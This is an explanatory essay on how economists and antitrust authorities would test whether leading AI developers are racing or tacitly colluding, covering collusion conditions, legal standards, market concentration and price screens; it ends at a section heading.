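# How economists would test whether AI developers are competing or tacitly colluding

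## What separates a race, tacit collusion and a cartel

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access in two main ways. People who use a chatbot or coding tool pay a monthly subscription. Software companies connect their own programs to the model through an API and pay for each token (a fragment of a word) that the model reads or writes. Developers usually quote API prices as two figures, so "$4/$20" means $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

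AI developers often do the same thing at the same time. Their list prices sometimes match to the dollar. Rivals have also released models within hours of each other. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI roll out cheaper models amid intensifying AI race* that this happened in September 2026, just after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for a slower pace of development. Firms may act alike because they are competing for the same customers and watching each other closely, or because they have stopped competing. To find out which, an investigator usually asks first whether collusion could last in the market at all, then examines prices, margins, release dates and what the rivals have told each other. These tests all depend on a few distinctions.

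### One price rise, four explanations

Suppose two developers raise their API prices by about 30 per cent in the same week. Economists call this parallel conduct, which means that rivals do the same thing at about the same time, whatever the cause. The price increases in this example could have at least four causes.

Both firms may have raised prices because something they both buy became more expensive. If chip rental costs rise, each developer has a reason to charge more even if it ignores the other's prices. In that case, an investigator would expect costs to rise before prices, and by enough to explain the price increase. Other sellers with the same costs would be expected to raise their prices too.

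Two firms' prices can also rise together because one firm raises its price for its own reasons and the second follows. Some of the first firm's customers switch to the second, which can then earn more by charging a higher price. In that case, the second firm's new price should be the one that maximizes its immediate profit, regardless of how the first firm might react. Both this kind of following and a shared rise in costs are compatible with a race, meaning independent rivalry in which each firm chooses the price, product and launch date that suit it best given what the others are doing.

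Under tacit collusion, each firm keeps its price high or its effort low without any agreement, because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price or increases its effort. Strong evidence would be a firm that kept its price high even though a cut would have raised its profit that month, in a market where rivals had punished earlier price cutters.

In a cartel, the firms have agreed, openly or secretly, to limit competition. The best evidence is direct evidence of the agreement, such as messages, minutes or a participant's account. A chart of the firms' prices could look the same with or without an agreement, so when direct evidence is missing, lawyers look for plus factors, which are evidence beyond parallel conduct that makes an agreement more likely than independent choice.

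AI developers have made few real price increases on which to try this. Token prices fell by 35 per cent between the end of June and 20 October 2026, according to figures from the expense-management firm Ramp in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT, Codex Usage Limits As Fundraising Plans Reportedly Shrink*. One rise came on 1 December, when Google doubled the price of two flagship models, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, to $4/$20, the same price at which Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Google's price page had for weeks labelled the lower rates introductory and given the date of the increase. An expiring launch discount is enough to explain the rise, but not why Google chose the same figures as Anthropic. The obvious guess is that Google followed Anthropic, though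 two firms can also choose the same round numbers by chance.

Anthropic planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2/$10 to $3/$15 on 1 September but cancelled the increase on 10 August, according to a Japanese log of price changes, oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026). Eleven days before the cancellation, OpenAI had cut the price of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, traces that summer's price cuts and thinks it reasonable to assume that the two firms were reacting to each other. A firm that cancels an announced increase just after a rival's cut is probably in a race, at least on that product.

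### A market with two sellers

A small worked market makes the difference between independent and joint pricing concrete. The one here comes from Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, who took it over from earlier research on collusion. Each unit costs 1 to supply. If the two sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of potential buyers who choose seller 1 is

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

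The 2 is how much buyers value either product, and the 0.25 is how different the two products seem to them. The final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁ each period. Lee gives an independent price of about 1.47 and a joint-profit price of about 1.93. The rest of the table follows from the formula.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
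| Both price independently | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge the joint-profit price | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| A undercuts while B holds | 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

At a price of 1.47, neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. A single owner of both products would charge 1.93. The sellers earn more at that price, but those who still buy pay 31 per cent more, and the share who buy nothing rises from 6 to 27 per cent. The higher price is also unstable, because if B charges 1.93, A earns the most by charging 1.66, and B's profit then falls below what it would have earned under open competition.

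The price of 1.66 is above 1.47, so a seller who thinks only of today's profit does raise its price when its rival does, but only part of the way. In this market, with costs and demand unchanged, a partial increase is consistent with independent pricing, but a full match at 1.93 is not. Other demand curves would give different numbers, so economists must estimate demand before applying the test to real firms.

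The margin is price minus marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), as a share of price. Here it is 32 per cent when the sellers compete and 48 per cent when they price jointly, so a large margin is not by itself a sign of collusion. The competitive margin should be smaller when products are more interchangeable. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), starts from two firms with identical products and costs, where competition drives the price down to cost. AI models are only partly interchangeable. Woolf argues that programmers can now swap one model for another with a toggle, which would push the competitive margin down.

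The threat of retaliation can stop A from undercutting its rivals. In the simplest form of retaliation, the rivals go back to competing. A gains 0.07 in the period when it undercuts, but if B then charges 1.47 permanently, A earns 0.11 less in every later period than it would have earned at 1.93. Unless A values present profit far more than future profit, undercutting leaves it worse off. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, retaliation works only if it costs the undercutting firm enough to deter it and the firms retaliating find it in their own interest to follow through. Some punishments are harsher than a return to normal competition. In one European case, shipping lines were alleged to have chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a targeted company's vessels.

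More sellers make the temptation worse. With four of them, Lee puts the independent price at 1.33 and the joint price at 2.05, and a seller who undercuts to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. That is a gain of about 70 per cent, against 22 per cent with two sellers. (Lee built the market to study whether AI programs that set prices learn to collude with one another, which is a different question from whether the companies that build AI models do.)

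### Where economists and courts draw the line

Economists care about the outcome, and the buyer pays 1.93 whether two sellers reach that price through mutual fear or explicit agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues use the term "tacit collusion" because the result may resemble that of an official cartel. They add that it need not involve communication or be collusion in the legal sense, and suggest that a lawyer might prefer "tacit coordination".

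Courts ask how the firms came to coordinate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, requires an agreement. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*, a dispute between two cigarette makers, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) described how firms in a concentrated market might in effect share monopoly power by recognising their common interests, and called the process "not in itself unlawful". Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust 101 Tacit Collusion* quotes a 2015 opinion by the judge and antitrust scholar Richard Posner, who held that tacit collusion does not violate the Sherman Act and said it "probably shouldn't be" a violation. One practical argument for this view is that a firm with one rival can't help knowing that the rival will respond, and a judge could hardly order it to set prices as if it didn't know.

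American merger law does address tacit collusion. In the same cigarette judgment, the Supreme Court noted that merger law has long treated the price coordination that comes with high concentration as a possible injury to competition. US authorities can therefore block a merger because it would make tacit collusion easier, but they have no Section 1 case against firms that collude tacitly without merging.

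European law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements, which the European Commission's 2023 guidelines define as a "concurrence of wills to cooperate", and concerted practices. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without reaching an agreement. To prove one, the Commission must show that the firms concerted with each other, that they then acted on the market, and that their concertation caused that conduct. Article 101 still does not cover interdependence alone. According to Mondaq's *Overview of the EU Commission's Guidance on Information Exchange*, firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, but they may not have direct or indirect contact that is likely to influence a rival's strategy.

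Economics and law therefore classify some cases differently. Two sellers who keep their price at 1.93 because each fears the other's reaction cost buyers as much as a cartel would, but they break no law in the United States. Two sellers who agree to charge 1.93 and break the agreement the next day do little damage, but the agreement is still unlawful under Article 101, for which an anti-competitive object is enough. Not every agreement restricts competition, however. Developers who settled on a common safety test would have an agreement in the Commission's sense, but whether it restricted competition would be a separate question.

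### What AI developers could collude over

AI developers can compete, or decline to compete, over API prices, subscription fees, usage limits, quality, release dates, the pace of research, hiring, and inputs such as chips and data-centre capacity. Similar behaviour on one of these can hide competition on another.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10/$50, two days after Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.1 at the same prices. But OpenAI charged $1 per million tokens for text that the model had already processed and read again from a cache, while Anthropic charged $0.25. Woolf estimates that these cache reads make up 96 to 99 per cent of token expenditure when programmers use AI agents for coding, so customers' bills differed despite the matching headline prices. Large customers also negotiate discounts that don't appear on price lists. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a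 report that Anthropic ends a customer's discount once the customer reaches the usage cap in its contract, while OpenAI has been cutting prices to catch up.

Subscriptions have the same problem, because a plan's usage limit determines how much a customer gets for the fee. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell plans at $100 and $200 a month, which looks like parallel pricing, but if one company doubles a plan's allowance, a customer who uses all of it pays half as much per task. On 29 October, according to oaoage's log, OpenAI doubled the agent and coding usage in two of its Pro plans. The next day Anthropic removed the five-hour cap for verified accounts on its $200 plan but kept the weekly cap. Limits can also tighten without a change in the monthly fee. OpenAI has since announced that from 31 December chat and coding will draw on one shared allowance.

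The three leading models were close in quality in November, scoring 65, 62 and 61 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). Hiring is harder to observe from outside, because a promise between developers not to recruit each other's researchers would not show up in prices or benchmark scores.

Economists should look at capacity as well as prices. Anthropic has committed about $600 billion to computing capacity over the next seven to ten years, according to Asianet Newsable. Ivaldi and colleagues note that in industries running near full capacity, firms can collude by building less, so that scarcity keeps prices up. AI developers could do this by jointly holding back on data centres, without needing to discuss prices. In one model described in Ivaldi and colleagues' report, collusion on prices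 breaks down temporarily when demand is weak, but collusion on capacity continues.

A similar split makes the autumn of 2026 hard to interpret. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) covered the releases as part of a price war. Among some 120,000 companies that used both firms' tools, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. This is strong evidence that the two firms compete for customers, but it is very little help in judging whether they might slow frontier research together.

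### Screens, proof and two ways to be wrong

A screen is a statistical check that flags suspicious markets for investigation but cannot prove collusion by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 markets in every 100 are collusive, and that a screen catches 4 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 95. It would flag 13 or 14 markets, and fewer than a third of those would be collusive. False alarms are a problem for screens wherever collusion is rare.

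Firms in a market with every feature that makes collusion sustainable may still compete as if each period were the last, because collusion and competition are both equilibria of the same game. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that theory alone cannot establish that firms are colluding, and that an investigator has to look at the history of the industry.

A court can mistake a competitive race for collusion. In the cigarette case, where the accusation concerned prices that were too low, the Supreme Court worried that mistaken findings of guilt would discourage the price cutting that antitrust law exists to protect. A developer that expected a lawsuit whenever it matched a rival's price cut might well stop doing so. This mistake is easier to make because a cut meant to punish a cheater initially looks identical to one meant to win customers. The Court thought it illogical to condemn a cut to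 a competitive level even when its purpose was to force a maverick back into collusion, since buyers gain in the meantime and the collusion may break down.

The other error is to miss a cartel, in which case buyers keep paying 1.93 for something that would sell for 1.47 under competition. A stricter screen produces fewer false alarms but misses more cartels. How strict it should be depends partly on how long a high price would last without intervention.

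## First step: could collusion among AI developers last?

A high price is likely to last only if each firm earns more by keeping it than by undercutting its rivals. Economists can work this out before they have any evidence of wrongdoing, using the number of rivals, how much they value future profits and how quickly they can retaliate. If undercutting would be more profitable, tacit collusion should end on its own, and similar prices probably have another cause. Otherwise, collusion remains possible.

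### The condition for collusion on price

Ivaldi and colleagues take the basic argument from a 1971 paper by James Friedman. Suppose n firms make identical products at the same cost. If they all charge the monopoly price, they earn a total profit of 1 each quarter, or 1/n each. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes every customer and earns the whole 1, but only for one quarter, because its rivals then cut their prices to cost and no firm earns a profit again.

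The discount factor d is what a dollar of profit next quarter is worth today, so a dollar two quarters away is worth d². For a firm that keeps colluding, the stream of profits is worth

(1/n) × (1 + d + d² + …) = (1/n) / (1 − d)

Undercutting is worth 1. Collusion therefore holds if (1/n) / (1 − d) is at least 1, which rearranges to

d ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to sustain collusion, and four need at least 0.75. The threshold rises with the number of firms because each firm has more customers to win from rivals and a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose.

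The condition is very easy to meet. A company that discounts the future at about 13 per cent a year has a d of 0.97 a quarter, far above 0.75 and high enough for even 33 equal firms to meet it. It is hard to believe that 33 firms could keep a price high through mutual fear alone. The calculation also leaves out how they would settle on a price without talking, which Ivaldi and colleagues think gets harder as the group grows, although they found little research on the point.

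The condition also assumes identical products. In Lee's four-seller market, where buyers see some difference between the products, the same comparison gives a threshold of about 0.54 instead of 0.75. Undercutting wins fewer of the rivals' customers there, which lowers the threshold by more than the smaller loss from a return to competition raises it. With other demand curves, product differences could raise the threshold instead.

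In theory, market growth makes collusion easier because future profits count for more. If the market grows by a fraction g each quarter, the condition becomes d(1 + g) ≥ 1 − 1/n. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate of $3 billion for the generative AI market in 2023. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar, in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* of an interview, puts spending outside China at $110 billion for the year to June 2026. The two estimates probably cover different things, but taken at face value they imply growth of about 43 per cent a quarter. At that rate d(1 + g) is 1.39, which makes the value of colluding forever infinite, so the condition almost stops making sense. Such growth has to end at some point, and while it lasts it attracts new firms, which the formula ignores.

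The economist George Stigler pointed out a different weakness in 1964, which is that rivals cannot punish a price cut they don't see. Suppose a cut stays hidden for T quarters. The defector earns the full 1 in each of them, and the condition becomes

dᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With four firms and a d of 0.97, the left side is 0.76 after nine quarters and 0.74 after ten. A secret price cut would therefore be worth making only if it stayed hidden for about ten quarters, or two and a half years. Anthropic's cancelled price rise suggests that rivals react to a public cut within two weeks. Private discounts take longer to discover, but rivals bidding for the same customers would surely hear of them within two and a half years.

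### Why a lasting lead matters more than secrecy

The calculation so far assumes that a defector earns nothing once its rivals respond. This is reasonable if the developer defects by cutting its price, which rivals can match, but much less so if it defects by training a better model, because customers may keep paying extra for that model even in a price war.

Let v be the share of monopoly profit that the defector keeps in every quarter after the first. Defecting is now worth 1 + dv/(1 − d), and collusion holds only if

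1/n ≥ (1 − d) + dv

With four firms and a d of 0.97, v can be at most 0.22/0.97, or about 23 per cent. The table gives the equivalent limits for other numbers of firms.

| Equal firms | Lowest d at which price collusion holds | Quarters a cut must stay hidden to break it (d = 0.97) | Lasting share of profit that breaks it (d = 0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 23 | above 48% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 14 | above 31% |
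| 4 | 0.75 | 10 | above 23% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 8 | above 18% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 4 | above 7% |

Secrecy does little damage to collusion because a patient firm hardly cares about a gain that lasts a few quarters. But it cares a great deal about its earnings in every quarter after that, and a lasting lead raises them. More patience doesn't solve this problem, because as d approaches 1, the limit on v rises only to 1/n, the share the firm already gets by colluding.

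The threat of a price war can stop working when one developer has a better model than the rest. Suppose four developers can each run a task for $2, and customers will pay up to $10 for an ordinary model and $13 for the best one. If the developers collude and split the market evenly, the leader earns $11 on a quarter of the tasks, an average of $2.75 for every task in the market. If a price war breaks out, the other three cut their price to $2. The leader can then charge just under $5 and serve everyone, earning about $3 on every task, so it prefers the price war.

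Ivaldi and colleagues reach the same result for a firm with a better product or lower costs, but the other firms can partly offset the problem by letting the leader have more of the market. In the example, a leader with 30 per cent of the tasks would earn $3.30 per task in the market and would keep colluding. But the firms would have to find that split without discussing it. The leader also needs enough computing capacity to serve everyone in a price war, which a developer short of chips would not have.

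Defecting also pays only if the lead lasts. If the defector's share of the profit is 50 per cent but falls to nothing when its rivals catch up, the lead must hold for about 20 quarters, or five years. No developer has publicly sustained a lead for anywhere near that long. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), studied token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. It found that Anthropic's share of tokens there peaked at about 50 per cent in early 2025, but by the middle of the year Google had overtaken it with just over 40 per cent.

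Market share also overstates v, because v is a share of what a single monopolist would earn. If a developer holds 40 per cent of a market in which competition has halved total profits, its v is 20 per cent.

How readily customers switch models affects how long a developer can profit from a technical lead. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, that use of a new model levels off within weeks and that apps commonly use several models at once. Such customers could quickly leave a developer that was losing its lead. But the later study with Demirer also used data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, where most firms that used more than one model still gave over 90 per cent of their usage to a single one. A leader might therefore keep some customers for a while after losing its technical advantage.

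A developer's expectations matter more here than what has happened so far. Korinek and Vipra attribute the heavy investment in AI to the very large rewards companies hope to earn later. A developer that believes the next breakthrough will give it a lasting lead has good reason to break a tacit understanding about research, even if every earlier lead faded within months.

Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion on research "very unlikely", for somewhat different reasons. They say that rivals cannot easily monitor one another's research, which takes a long time and has uncertain results. The arithmetic suggests that, for patient firms, the lasting effect of success is a bigger obstacle than the lack of monitoring. A developer can hide a training run for months, but it generally has to sell the model to earn money from it, and then everyone can see what it has done.

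### How many sellers there are, and who can join them

Ivaldi and colleagues also list market features that help or hinder collusion. They give most weight to barriers to entry, how often the firms interact and the role of innovation. Collusion is unlikely if newcomers can enter freely, if the firms rarely interact, or if innovation drives the industry. They give somewhat less weight to the number of firms and how similar they are, but these are easier to measure.

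Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the index for AI inference, the business of running models for paying customers, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from just over two equal firms to almost five. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while the share of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, rose from zero to 13 per cent.

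Du had no data on transaction volumes and estimated the shares indirectly, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The direction of change is easier to trust. Korinek and Vipra likewise put the combined share of OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold services built on OpenAI's models, at 69 per cent of generative AI spending in 2023. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, using an older US threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. The market is still highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800.

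Shares look different again on OpenRouter, where Google and Anthropic together handled more than half of all tokens until September 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and start-ups. It's a small part of the market, processing a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025 up to December, about as many as Azure's AI service handled in the second quarter alone. None of these figures measures how research capacity is divided, which would matter more for a slowdown than for prices.

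Five roughly equal sellers would be more than European regulators have usually worried about. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, examined European merger cases and found that the Commission treated tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to markets with two fairly similar firms. This is evidence of where regulators expected collusion, but they could have overlooked it elsewhere.

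Many new firms have entered the AI market, but mostly to develop or host open-weight models. The number of companies with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. Of those 85, 75 published the parameters of their models, so any host with enough chips could sell access to them. Only ten kept their models closed, the same number as in April. The number of companies hosting models more than tripled to 90. Each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models had at least ten hosts, so tacit collusion among the hosts of any one of them would be very fragile.

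Newcomers that force prices down to cost for one quarter and then leave would have to appear in more than nine quarters out of ten to make collusion collapse, if Ivaldi and colleagues' two-firm calculation is extended to four firms with a d of 0.97. A newcomer that stays and keeps pricing at cost is far more damaging, because it leaves no collusive profit to protect.

Open-weight models are a lasting threat to collusion. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot join a later price rise on that model, because other hosts can keep selling it cheaply. Developers could withhold the weights of their next models, but the published ones would still limit what anyone could charge for similar quality.

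How tight that limit is depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had been about four months behind on its general capability index since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

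Chinese developers have done much of the recent catching up. According to the investor Tunguz, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 three days later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. If they are right, the leaders face competition in their most valuable line of business.

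Many customers still don't treat open-weight models as equivalent to closed ones. Demirer and colleagues found them about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of OpenRouter tokens went from 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August and back to 25 per cent in December. Buyers may distrust the benchmarks, or they may care about privacy, support or a familiar brand. The leading developers could collude over the premium these customers will pay. They would have much less success raising the price of routine translation or summarising.

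A joint research slowdown could also erode the leading developers' four-month lead. If they paused and the open-weight developers kept up their pace, the lead would be gone in about four months. The lead might last longer if open-weight developers depend on copying the leaders' models, because the pause would leave them less to copy.

### Transparency, symmetry and computing capacity

Developers can see one another's list prices at any time, and OpenRouter publishes token volumes for each model. This makes the market unusually transparent for its size, except for negotiated discounts.

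When firms can't see one another's prices, a firm whose sales drop can't tell whether a rival has undercut it or customers have bought less. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a model in which firms start a price war whenever their sales collapse and return to the high price after a fixed time. The war must be long enough to deter cheating, although a fall in demand will sometimes start one when nobody has cheated. An investigator who finds occasional price wars among AI developers therefore can't rule out collusion.

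Firms in a transparent market may also be unsure what counts as breaking a tacit agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether not upsetting a competitor means avoiding only price cuts or also improvements in quality. If an AI developer doubles the usage allowance on a $200 subscription, or releases a better model at the old price, its rivals have to decide whether this is a normal product update or a breach of the agreement.

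Firms find it easier to collude when they are alike. A firm with much lower costs has less to fear from a price war, and it may also want a lower price than the others do. The leading AI models had similar benchmark scores in November, which removes one difference between their developers. But the developers differ in how much they earn from other businesses. Meta could give its Llama models away because it earned its money from advertising, as Korinek and Vipra explained in 2024. A firm that gains from cheap AI would have less reason to help other developers keep prices high.

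Firms can also differ in patience. A firm with a 25% market share keeps colluding only if its own quarterly discount factor is at least 0.75. An established company should easily meet that threshold, but a start-up that expects to run out of money within months might not.

Scarce computing capacity can both help and hinder collusion. A developer without spare chips gains little from undercutting its rivals, because it cannot serve the customers it would win, but for the same reason it cannot threaten them with a price war. Ivaldi and colleagues find that these two effects work against each other when all firms are equally constrained, but that unequal capacity clearly hinders collusion, because the largest firm has the most to gain from undercutting and the least to fear from retaliation.

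They also note that if the whole industry can't meet demand, each firm can sell everything it produces at the monopoly price without colluding. This may describe part of the AI market. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, even though the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023. An investigator who saw high prices in such a market would have to rule out scarcity as the cause before inferring collusion.

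Building data centres raises a problem similar to that of the research lead. If a developer secretly builds more than its share, its rivals can't undo the extra capacity by punishing it. Ivaldi and colleagues cite work by the economist Kai-Uwe Kühn showing that firms cannot collude on capacity if demand is constant and the capacity never wears out. But in AI, demand is growing and chips go out of date, so rivals have regular chances to retaliate by building more themselves. Collusion on capacity is therefore harder to dismiss than collusion on research.

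### Innovation, large orders and contact across markets

Ivaldi and colleagues argue that innovation undermines collusion because a firm that might soon lose its market has little reason to protect future profits. In their model, each period has a probability ρ of an innovation drastic enough to drive all the existing firms, or all but one, out of business. For n firms, the condition for collusion to last becomes d(1 − ρ) ≥ 1 − 1/n. With four firms and a d of 0.97, collusion fails if ρ is above 23 per cent a quarter, or roughly one such innovation a year.

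AI developers release better models far more often than that, but no model has yet driven its main rivals out of the market. GPT-4 perhaps came closest. In September 2023 it was well ahead of every other model, and OpenAI had most of the market. But by November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 developers had produced a better model than the original GPT-4. Frequent improvements that rivals soon match don't count as drastic in this model of collusion, so an investigator should be wary of concluding from fast progress alone that AI developers can't collude on price.

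Large, infrequent orders also weaken collusion, because winning one is worth a lot and rivals must wait to retaliate. The US government has exploited this by buying vaccines in bulk. Most AI sales are small and frequent, since API customers can change supplier from one day to the next. With four firms and a d of 0.97, a single order would have to be worth nearly eleven quarters of the whole industry's normal profit to justify undercutting. Even a very large government or corporate contract would be worth far less than that.

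Swings in demand also affect collusion. It is weakest at the start of a downturn, when sales are still high but firms expect them to fall. If AI developers expected a slump in spending, each would have more reason to cut its price before the slump.

Firms that meet in several markets can punish a rival in one market for what it does in another. Ivaldi and colleagues give an example with two firms that are alone in one market and face a third competitor in another. Collusion in the second market alone would require a discount factor of at least 0.67. If the two firms let the third have a larger share of that market and use the first market to discipline each other, they can collude in both markets with a discount factor of 0.60.

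OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell API access, subscriptions and coding tools, and they also compete for researchers and chips. If one of them broke an understanding about research, the others could respond with cheaper subscriptions or more generous usage limits. How much this would hurt the defector depends again on its lead, because not all customers who want the best model would leave for a cheaper one.

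### Fierce competition or an emerging oligopoly

Economists have described this market both as competitive and as at risk of concentration, sometimes in the same paper. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra wrote of "fierce competition" and said many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They also warned that economies of scale could concentrate the market later, because a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers.

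Du similarly argues that falling concentration makes antitrust action less urgent, but calls the market a "tight oligopoly" because four firms still hold 81 per cent of it. The two descriptions are compatible, because an oligopoly is a market with few sellers, and those sellers can still compete hard.

As evidence of competition, Korinek and Vipra cite xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok-2 model ranked among the top three developers' models within 17 months of the company's founding. They took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter the market. This evidence is weaker now because the amount needed has probably risen a great deal. Demirer and colleagues also found frequent turnover among the leading models, but they read the unchanged number of closed developers as a sign that the market is maturing and that new closed entrants face diminishing returns.

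The competitive description fits routine work best, where dozens of hosts sell open-weight models at a small fraction of the price of closed ones. The case for an oligopoly is stronger among customers who insist on the best model for difficult coding or research. So few companies sell those models, and their list prices are so visible, that tacit collusion on price could last if it ever began. The most they could charge would be the open-weight price plus whatever a four-month lead over open-weight models is worth to those customers, so a longer lead would let them charge more.

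## Second step: what price patterns reveal

Tacit collusion over the price of the best models could last if it began, so the next step is to examine prices. Colluding firms tend to leave patterns in price data, which Harrington (2006), in *Behavioral Screening and the Detection of Cartels*, calls collusive markers. A price screen is a search for one of these patterns. Its main advantage is that an outsider can often run it without knowing the firms' costs.

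Screens have a mixed record. In the 1970s the US Department of Justice had a unit that investigated identical bids in government auctions. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) reports that the unit found no conspiracies in six years. Some later screens did better. *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* (Harrington and Imhof) describes one that justified a surprise inspection of South African cement producers, after which firms applied for leniency and convictions followed. *Recent Successes of Screens for Conspiracies and Manipulations* (Abrantes-Metz, 2014) reports that the Wall Street Journal used a screen in 2008 to suggest that someone was manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, before official investigations began.

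### Prices that hardly move

The best-known evidence for a price screen comes from a bid-rigging case involving frozen fish. In the late 1980s several companies rigged their bids to supply seafood to a US military purchasing centre in Philadelphia. The conspiracy collapsed in 1988 after reports of an investigation. Abrantes-Metz and her co-authors compared the price of one product, perch fillets, before and after the collapse. They also had price data for fresh perch, the main input.

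| Dollars per pound | During the conspiracy | After the collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean price | 3.54 | 2.97 | −16% |
| Standard deviation of price | 0.08 | 0.28 | +263% |
| Mean cost of fresh perch | 0.72 | 0.77 | +7% |
| Standard deviation of cost | 0.11 | 0.17 | +52% |

The average price fell even though the cost of the fish had risen slightly. The price also became more variable, as its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) more than quadrupled from 0.022 to 0.095. Costs also became more variable, but not nearly enough to explain this increase.

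Economists have several explanations for why colluding firms change their prices less. The simplest is that cartel members have to agree on every change, so they make fewer of them. Another comes from a model by Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico that Harrington summarises. Each firm knows only its own costs, and the most profitable arrangement would give all the sales to the firm with the lowest costs. But every firm would then claim to have low costs. The cartel could discourage lying by setting a low price whenever a firm made that claim, but patient firms earn more by keeping both prices and market shares constant. Cartels may also avoid large price changes because these make buyers suspicious.

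Collusion does not always reduce price variation. Harrington cites research that found less variation than usual during the lysine cartel but more during the citric acid cartel. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues used their own screen to look for clusters of neighbouring stations with high and unusually steady prices among 279 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, and found none. The coefficient of variation at the most variable station was only about one and a half times that at the steadiest. They acknowledged that the stations might have been competing, or that the screen might have missed collusion.

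Applied to AI prices, this screen would flag the closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a closed model on OpenRouter changed in only 1.8 per cent of weeks, or 0.9 per cent when weighted by usage. For open-weight models, the figures were 5.5 and 10.5 per cent. A rate of 0.9 per cent implies one price change about every two years, which is longer than most models stay popular. Developers usually kept a closed model at its launch price for its whole life and often priced its successor about the same. For example, Anthropic charged nearly identical prices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

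A developer can keep its price fixed without coordinating with its rivals. AI models go out of date so quickly that a developer can compete by launching a better one at the old price. Open-weight model prices are also a poor benchmark for closed ones, because many hosts sell exactly the same open-weight model and compete mainly on price and speed. It would be more suspicious if several developers of closed models had changed their prices frequently and then all stopped at about the same time.

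Comparing sellers of the same closed model could also mislead an investigator. Amazon, Google and Anthropic have charged almost exactly the same for Claude. Demirer and colleagues attribute this kind of uniformity to contracts between the developer and the cloud companies. Because these sellers all offer one developer's model, their matching prices are not evidence of collusion between developers.

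All these figures are list prices up to December 2025, and negotiated prices may vary much more. Steady list prices could still reflect collusion, because some cartels have fixed list prices and left members free to offer discounts.

### Prices that ignore costs

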